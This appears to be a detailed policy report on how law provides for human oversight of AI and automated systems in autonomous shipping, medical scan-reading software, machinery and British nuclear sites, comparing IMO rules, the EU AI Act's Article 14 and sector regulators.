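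The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships applies to a ship only if its technology replaces or supplements work that people on board would otherwise do, and existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for that technology. More automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out that the Code can apply even if the ship has a crew.

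The Code is voluntary, so almost every provision uses the word "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a mandatory version is due for adoption by 1 July 2030 and would enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

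Before then, governments are to collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". In May, the committee ran out of time to discuss how this phase would work and postponed the discussion to December. Ships certified in the meantime may therefore operate without anyone recording the experience in a comparable form.

### Where the master may be

Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work on board or at a remote operations centre, from which people operate some or all of the ship's functions. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

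The Code says the master should be on board whenever crew or other people are. A company that moves the master ashore but leaves an engineer on board is therefore not following the Code. Read literally, the rule would also require a master on board as soon as a crewless ship rescued someone from the water. Another provision contradicts that reading by letting rescued people communicate with the remote centre. The mandatory version should resolve this contradiction.

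The Code does not expressly allow or forbid one master to command several ships. A centre that operates several ships needs a document for each one setting out the minimum staff, and a plan for sharing the watches. Every state where one of the ships is registered (its flag state) must approve that plan. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. In an emergency, the master must be able to take control until it is over, and nobody can do that properly for two ships at once.

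SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes one solution in which a shore crew watches several ships and transfers responsibility to another crew if more than one ship has trouble. Under the Code, a new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The second crew would have to take that time during an emergency, unless it had already been following the ships.

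### Understanding and overriding the ship

The Code lists abilities similar to those in Article 14 of the AI Act. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret its systems' output, supervise the systems, verify their decisions and override them if required. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The master must also approve a voyage plan before the navigation system may use or change it.

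The Code does not mention automation bias. Its closest provision is that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive. But it is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task. Read literally, this would rule out any autonomous function that a person ashore could not perform as safely as the machine.

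Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training, plus training in remote work. The UK government's *RO Training Descriptor* outlines a possible path in which a candidate completes a course, trains on the particular centre and vessel, and gains experience of keeping watch there before taking a more advanced course.

A flag state may treat a remote centre as an extension of the ship's bridge under the watchkeeping rules. According to the IMO, one delegation objected that there was too little experience of how such centres perform to decide this.

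### When the ship loses its link

The Code separates a fault in one system from a danger to the whole ship. Each autonomous system has an operational design domain, and the ship has an "operational envelope", the conditions in which it can operate safely as a whole. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | A camera fails, but the other sensors are sufficient | The voyage continues within the envelope |
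| Fallback state | The ship loses its link and can no longer stay within the envelope | It follows a planned response, such as slowing down, holding position or anchoring |
| Beyond the fallback state | The anchor drags towards the shore | The company activates a contingency plan, such as calling tugs |

The connection should survive any single failure, and the ship should be able to anchor automatically or by remote command. No one fallback suits a whole voyage, because a ship that stops in a shipping lane may obstruct others and many fjords are too deep to anchor in. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may therefore need more than one independent fallback at any given time.

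The ship should also notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. If the link has failed, that message won't arrive, and the centre has to infer the danger from the loss of contact. Until the link returns, the master remains responsible for the ship but cannot supervise it, so safety depends on how well the company designed and tested the fallback.

If the centre suffers a cyberattack, the link to the ship still works but the orders may be false. There should be a way to cut the centre off safely. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another secure location.

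### How well people can watch from ashore

Experiments with remote ship operators have been few and small. The EU-funded MUNIN project, which ended in 2015, designed a centre where one person would monitor six ships. Its simulator trials had only a handful of participants. They helped researchers find problems, such as operators losing the physical feel of a ship's movement, but could not establish how often an operator would respond too late.

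Ship operators usually have more time to react than car operators. At 12 knots, a ship covers a nautical mile in five minutes, so two ships approaching head-on at that speed from six miles apart meet in 15 minutes. But if the sensors first detect a kayak half a mile ahead, the operator has two and a half minutes to understand the alert and turn the ship. The Code requires "ample time" for operators to establish situational awareness but gives no figure.

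An error that grows slowly can go unnoticed for much longer. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation aerial had come loose some 34 hours earlier, and the autopilot had been steering by estimated positions ever since. Officers on the bridge could have found the error with their other instruments. A remote operator who saw only the ship's calculated position would have been even less likely to notice it.

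Watchkeeping on board is also imperfect. In Project Horizon, an EU-funded study published in 2012, 90 officers kept watches in simulators on the rotating shifts common at sea. In the bridge trials at a Swedish university, roughly 40% to 45% of participants briefly fell asleep at least once. Operators ashore could work shorter shifts and sleep at home, which may offset some of the disadvantages of being far from the ship.

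### Can a machine follow the collision rules?

The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG) apply to crewless ships as they do to others. The MASS Code requires autonomous ships to comply and gives them no privileges. The disputed rules are those that depend on a seafarer's judgement. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", Rule 8 requires action "in ample time", and Rule 2 refers to "the ordinary practice of seamen".

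On a strict reading, only people can see, hear and practise seamanship, so a ship without human lookouts breaks the rules however well it steers. Others interpret the rules by their purpose, so a ship keeps a proper lookout if its cameras and microphones detect at least as much as a human lookout would. The second reading is more convincing for Rule 5, which also calls for "all available means". A remote master can add a seafarer's judgement if the system alerts them early enough.

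Rule 2 of the international collision regulations is hard to program because it sometimes requires a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. The steering rules mostly describe encounters between two vessels, so when several are close together, a turn that follows the rules for one may endanger another. Fixed minimum passing distances would be easier to test, but a distance that is safe in a busy strait may be dangerously small in the open sea.

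People also disagree about how to interpret these rules. In 2015 the *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1* collided outside a port in the United Arab Emirates. Two English courts held that the rule for crossing ships did not apply, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they had misinterpreted it. A machine should not have to settle such questions in seconds, but it does need to recognise an ambiguous situation and keep well clear.

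Trials suggest that software can handle much ordinary traffic. In 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay, with its autonomous system in use more than 97% of the time. The voyage took about 40 hours, so the system could have been out of use for an hour, during which a crew on board was available. Japan's second series of trials uses four vessels and two remote centres, according to the IMO.

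### Flag, port and coastal states

Authority over a ship depends partly on where it is registered and partly on where it sails:

| Body | Power over a crewless cargo ship |
|---|---|
| Flag state | Approves the ship and its remote centre, and sets the minimum staff |
| Classification society | Surveys the ship and can issue certificates on the flag state's behalf |
| Port state | Inspects foreign ships in its ports and can detain unsafe ones |
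| Coastal state | Regulates traffic in its waters, within limits set by the law of the sea |

Classification societies are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them. Shipowners pay the societies, so each society has a commercial reason to keep its clients. A flag state with little expertise in AI may still rely heavily on a society's judgement, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

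The ship needs a safety certificate, and its remote centre needs a separate one for each ship it operates. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey. During testing, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for a limited time and area. Some delegates had wanted the Code to clarify whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these, and the adopted text gives the task to the flag state. A certificate does not remove another country's powers over tests off its coast.

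Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles. The coastal state may not impose its own rules on their design or crewing unless it is applying generally accepted international rules, and a new voluntary code would be hard to describe in those terms. A state has much more freedom to set conditions of entry to its ports and internal waters. During the IMO debate, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

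Port inspectors enforce treaties, so they can act on breaches of SOLAS but cannot detain a ship merely because it departs from the voluntary Code. However, the people and screens they need to see may be at a remote operations centre in another country. The centre should be able to share certificates electronically, but the Code lists only the flag state and accident investigators as parties who must be given logged data on request.

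### The European agency and marine equipment

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) gives the Commission and Member States technical support, inspects classification societies, and visits national authorities to check how they apply EU law. It does not certify ships or license crews, and has no role comparable to EASA's in aviation. Its main contribution to crewless shipping is a method for assessing the risks of automated functions. The IMO Code lists this method among those applicants can use.

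Article 105 of the AI Act amends the Marine Equipment Directive to add a duty to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. The directive covers equipment such as radar and navigation systems on EU-registered ships, and notified bodies check this equipment. The technical standards come largely from the IMO and international standards organisations. The Commission may write its own standards only in exceptional circumstances, to address a serious threat to safety, health or the environment.

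Article 105 is therefore likely to have the most effect when the EU helps develop international standards. If the Commission supported a standard for AI that detects small boats, it would have to consider whether an operator could understand and override the AI's output. The directive does not cover the ship as a whole or equipment installed in a control room ashore, so it could cover a warning display on the bridge but not the same display ashore.

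### Why *Yara Birkeland* kept its crew

The fertiliser company Yara and the technology company Kongsberg announced the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* in 2017. They planned to operate it remotely in 2019 and fully autonomously from 2020. Maritime Danmark's *Yara har taget levering af Yara Birkeland* reports that the pandemic slightly delayed the ship and that it would sail with a conventional crew until the technology and the law were ready.

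Kongsberg announced a two-year test period, after which the Yara Birkeland would be certified as autonomous. A centre in Horten was to operate the ship. It has carried containers from Yara's factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik since April 2022, at first three days a week, according to Aasen. He describes a "minimal crew" on board and monitoring from land. Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* confirms that the crew stayed.

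The companies have since tried to move jobs off the ships one at a time. In a trial that Kongsberg describes, a chief engineer ashore manages systems on *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges belonging to the grocery company ASKO. The chief engineer's job was sensible to move first because it already consisted largely of monitoring automated systems. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, acting for the flag state, and the classification society DNV oversaw the tests. Ship Technology reports that the crew on one ASKO vessel has fallen from six to three and would fall to two after full approval.

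Kongsberg attributes the gradual approach to regulations and classification requirements that are still changing. SINTEF adds that the technology is immature and that nobody had taken such a ship through approval before. Kongsberg sells the technology, so it has an interest in stressing the rules. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because an authority cannot write precise requirements for a system until it knows how the system fails.

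Norway has approved crewless operation elsewhere. *Reach Remote 1*, a small vessel for underwater work, began operating in April 2025, escorted by a support vessel whose crew could watch it. In October it sailed to a Shell gas field without the escort, according to Offshore Engineer's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations*. People control it remotely, and it does not have to carry containers through a narrow fjord with many pleasure boats.

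*Yara Birkeland* sails only within Norway, so the IMO Code does not automatically apply to it. If Norway chose to apply the Code's rule on masters, the captain would have to stay on board as long as anyone else did. With a crew of two, the companies could then not move the captain ashore and leave a deckhand on board. They would have to show that the ship could operate without either of them.

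## Medical devices, machinery and nuclear plants

Outside transport, the person overseeing an AI system often has more time, or a safer way to stop it. A radiologist can look at a scan again, and a factory can cut the power to a robot. In a nuclear reactor, separate equipment starts a shutdown whether or not anyone has noticed the problem. These sectors also divide supervision in different ways:

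| | AI that reads scans (EU) | AI safety system in a machine (EU) | AI at a nuclear site (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must be able to do | Check the output against the images and reject it | Stop the machine or move it to a safe position | Recognise bad output and start protective systems, but not block them |
| Who approves before use | Notified body | Manufacturer or notified body, depending on the machine | Site operator, with the regulator's permission for the most significant changes |
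| Who inspects during use | Notified body and national device authority | Market surveillance authority and labour inspectorate | Nuclear regulator |
| Who can stop the system | Clinician, hospital, notified body or national authority | Operator, employer or either authority | Automatic protection, site operator or regulator |

### A scan reader from classification to the hospital

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Under the Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745, software that informs a diagnosis is at least in class IIa, on a scale from I to III. It is in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must assess devices from class IIa upwards, so the program is high-risk under the AI Act. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article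 14 is due to apply to the program directly from 2 August 2028.

No EU agency approves medical devices the way EASA certifies aircraft. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body to assess the device, and 51 such bodies were available in October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a list of codes that specify what each body may assess under the Act. One code covers AI in medical devices and another covers AI that processes images and video, so a body with expertise only in hip implants should not assess AI that reads medical scans. Where device law provides for it, a body can apply for designation under both laws in a single procedure.

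The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and can suspend or withdraw its certificate. The manufacturer must report serious incidents to the national device authority within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. The authority can order a correction or take the program off the market. But if the program misses a bleed and leaves the scan at the bottom of the list, and the patient dies after waiting four hours, the hospital may record a staffing problem rather than a device failure.

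The hospital is the deployer, so Article 26 will require it to assign competent people with the authority to reject the program's advice. At the least, a radiologist needs to be able to reject a false finding, such as an artefact flagged as a bleed, add a finding the program missed, and change the order of the list. False alarms are the easiest to correct because the radiologist looks at those scans first. To catch a missed bleed, someone has to read every scan within a safe time, whatever priority the program has given it.

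Some products already remove that reading. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification for a program that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds no abnormality. A hospital can check samples afterwards and let doctors request a second reading, but nobody sees most of these results before they reach the patient's record. This will be difficult to reconcile with Article 14 unless sampling counts as effective oversight. The question may not arise if the design stays the same after August 2028, because the Act exempts unchanged designs that were already on the market. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, but it is unclear whether that includes every public hospital.

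The Commission could also narrow Article 14 for medical devices if it finds that device law protects patients equally well. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to consider users' training. But it has no equivalent to Article 14's list of what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, so the Commission would have little basis for dropping the whole article.

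### What wrong advice does to clinicians

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, tested how well clinicians resist bad advice from AI. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked first without AI, then with predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and a deliberately biased one in others. The biased model would, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was at least 80 years old.

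| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations were coloured areas on the X-ray that showed which parts had influenced the model. When the model was biased, these areas could be irrelevant to the disease, which should have warned an attentive reader. But any benefit from the explanations was too small to rule out chance. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased.

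The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the ordinary one. At that ratio, a hospital would lose more than it gained from using a model that was biased on over a fifth of its cases. The participants were answering an online survey, and the effect on a ward could be smaller, because clinicians there can examine the patient and ask a colleague, or larger, because they have other patients waiting. In either case, clinicians will often follow a model even when they can see the image themselves and are free to disagree.

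Clinicians may also become worse at working without AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. But it suggests that switching off a medical AI system, like switching off the rail dispatcher's software, may not restore the earlier level of safety.

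### The clinician's role under American law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such devices itself, and its January 2025 draft guidance treats the user and the software as a team. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) explains that manufacturers should assess whether users rely on the software too much or too little. For instance, a company selling a tool that predicts sepsis should test whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the model is. In some cases, the company may have to compare clinicians using the tool with clinicians using a similar device without AI.

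That comparison would be more useful to a hospital than the model's accuracy alone. Henry and Forton also suggest that software could require users to check its output when its confidence is low. This would not have helped much with Jabbour's biased model if its confidence was high when it was wrong.

Under a 2016 law, the FDA does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the scan reader would still need FDA clearance. In the EU, a doctor's ability to review the output does not take a scan reader out of the high-risk class.

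### Medical devices may still leave Section A

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said the Act's requirements would effectively move into the device regulations, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* adds that the Commission would update the annexes of those regulations, taking the AI Act into account.

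Doctors and manufacturers disagree about the effect of moving medical devices from Section A to Section B. CPME, which represents national medical associations, asked legislators in its *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to keep devices in Section A so that human oversight and other safeguards would still apply. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices in Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose "meaningful high-risk obligations". MedTech Europe, the industry association, replies in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that oversight would continue under device law. It gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples, whose maker must already prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale.

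Clinical evidence can show that a model misses cancers, and a second assessment of the same evidence would add little. But evidence that a model is accurate does not prove that a pathologist will notice when the model is wrong. Whether patients lose protection depends on what the Commission writes into device law and when it does so.

The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments supported a single framework for medical AI. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. The reform would keep notified bodies but make their involvement more proportionate to a device's risk, and the European Medicines Agency would support coordination among national authorities. In June the Council expected the European Parliament to vote in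 early 2027, but the vote is now due in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, but they have time to remove devices from Section A before Article 14 applies to those devices.

### Why machinery moved to Section B

Machinery has already moved from Section A to Section B. In March 2026 Parliament voted to move all Section A products. The Council resisted, and the dispute caused negotiations to collapse on 28 April, according to the British technology association techUK. The compromise reached in early May moved only machinery.

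Industry had also wanted the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The association's own estimate should be treated as an upper limit, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to avoid some duplication by combining its requirements with their existing risk and quality management.

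The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It contains some human oversight requirements of its own. A driverless forklift in a warehouse, for example, must have a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts them to danger. The regulation calls this person a supervisor, but their role is human oversight, like that of Germany's technical supervisor. They may use the function only to stop or start the forklift or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The forklift must not run unless the function is active.

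In one respect this is stricter than Article 14, which does not require the overseer to see what the machine is doing. But these provisions concern the forklift's movements, and do not require the supervisor to understand why its neural network misclassified a crouching worker as a box, or to remain aware of automation bias.

### What the Commission must add by August 2028

The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists safety requirements for machines. These additions must reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's other high-risk requirements, provide a level of protection consistent with the Act, and apply by 2 August 2028.

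Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the acts by around the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. A manufacturer might have only four months between seeing the adopted text and having to comply with it.

Until machinery law has its own technical standards for AI, manufacturers can use those developed for the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with the officially recognised AI Act standards, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements. The AI Act standards are also late, however. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must meanwhile base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

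The obligation to write these rules answers much of the objection that Health Action International raised about medical devices. Protection could still become weaker in three ways:

- **A late act would leave a gap.** Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now they depend on the Commission, which has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems.
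- **The employer's duty disappears.** The Commission does not have to reflect Article 26, so the new rules need not require a warehouse to give a competent person the authority to stop the forklift. EU workplace law requires employers to train people who use machines, but it is much less specific about AI.
- **The new requirements concern health and safety.** Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. This matters if the forklift's cameras can record how fast each worker moves.

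The rules will also cover only some of the AI used in machinery. They apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which requires a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation demands one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Most industrial models stop learning before they are sold, and it is debatable whether this description covers them. If it does not, many manufacturers will assess their own products, and the Commission's new requirements will not apply to those products. The same condition applied when machinery was in Section A, so the move to Section B did not create this problem.

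Once a product is in use, the market surveillance authority checks it and can order its withdrawal, while the labour inspectorate checks the workplace and can stop dangerous work. If workers on every shift override a forklift's safety stop because it is triggered by shadows, the inspectorate will see them doing it, but only the manufacturer can fix the cause.

### How the British nuclear regulator approaches AI

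National authorities supervise nuclear safety, even within the EU. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects the company holding the site licence to prove that it meets them. The company does this with a safety case, like those for driverless cars. It also assesses how much a change, such as introducing AI, matters for safety, and needs ONR's permission only if the change is significant enough.

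ONR has published several papers on AI since 2020. In 2024 it issued one on its general approach and another with the Canadian and American regulators. In the joint paper, the regulators say that the safeguards needed depend on the consequences of an AI failure and on how autonomous the AI is. An error in a program that predicts when a pump will need maintenance may cost money, and an engineer has days to question the prediction. A robot that moves radioactive waste can do damage within seconds. It needs closer human oversight, but it also needs protection that does not depend on people, because they react too slowly.

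Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, develops this reasoning, though it is not ONR policy. It recommends examining the whole system around the AI before the AI component. The relevant characteristics include how autonomous the AI is, whether it changes over time, how well the rest of the system tolerates its failures, and what people and automatic monitors can do about them. An operator may have to act as an "intelligent supervisor" who recognises the symptoms of a failing model. This requires more than knowing how to stop the system, so the report also covers the competence of staff and their organisation.

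The consultancy Adelard mostly assumes that models do not keep learning in service, because otherwise the company would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe. EASA reached the same position for aircraft. Adelard also expects some AI to arrive without anyone deliberately choosing it, since commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models.

### Protection that works without AI or people

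Nuclear plants separate the systems that control a process from those that stop it when it becomes dangerous. In a worked example, a robot controlled by AI lifts containers of radioactive waste inside a sealed cell while an operator watches on camera. A separate switch, with no AI in it, cuts the power if a container rises too high. Suppose the AI attempts a dangerous lift once a year, the operator fails to stop one such lift in ten, and the switch fails one time in 1,000.

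| Protection in place | Expected accidents |
|---|---|
| Operator only | One in 10 years |
| Switch only | One in 1,000 years |
| Operator and switch | One in 10,000 years |

With the switch in place, a much worse AI model or a tired operator would still be tolerable. The company can then justify using the robot without proving that the neural network is almost perfect, which nobody could do by testing alone. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, but one broken height sensor could send false readings to the AI, the switch and the operator's screen at once.

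ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, which apply to all technology, similarly limit dependence on people. For faults that develop quickly, protection should start automatically, and the plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes. Staff must be able to start the protective systems, but should never be able to block a system that is acting correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's state and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

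This is almost the reverse of Article 14, under which a person must be able to override the AI system. Both rules can apply at the same plant. An operator should be free to reject the robot's plan but not to disable the switch that limits its height. The British rule works because engineers can define a safe state in advance and test simple equipment that brings it about. Radiologists have no such safeguard, because no simple switch can detect that a scan-reading AI has missed a bleed.

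The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects nuclear sites throughout their lives. Its standard licence conditions require suitably qualified people to carry out work that affects safety, and another condition lets ONR direct a company to shut down any plant or process on its site. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Britain. In the EU, Annex III of the Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity, so an AI system at a nuclear power station might have to satisfy both the nuclear regulator and the Act. The same system at a waste store would probably have to satisfy only the regulator.
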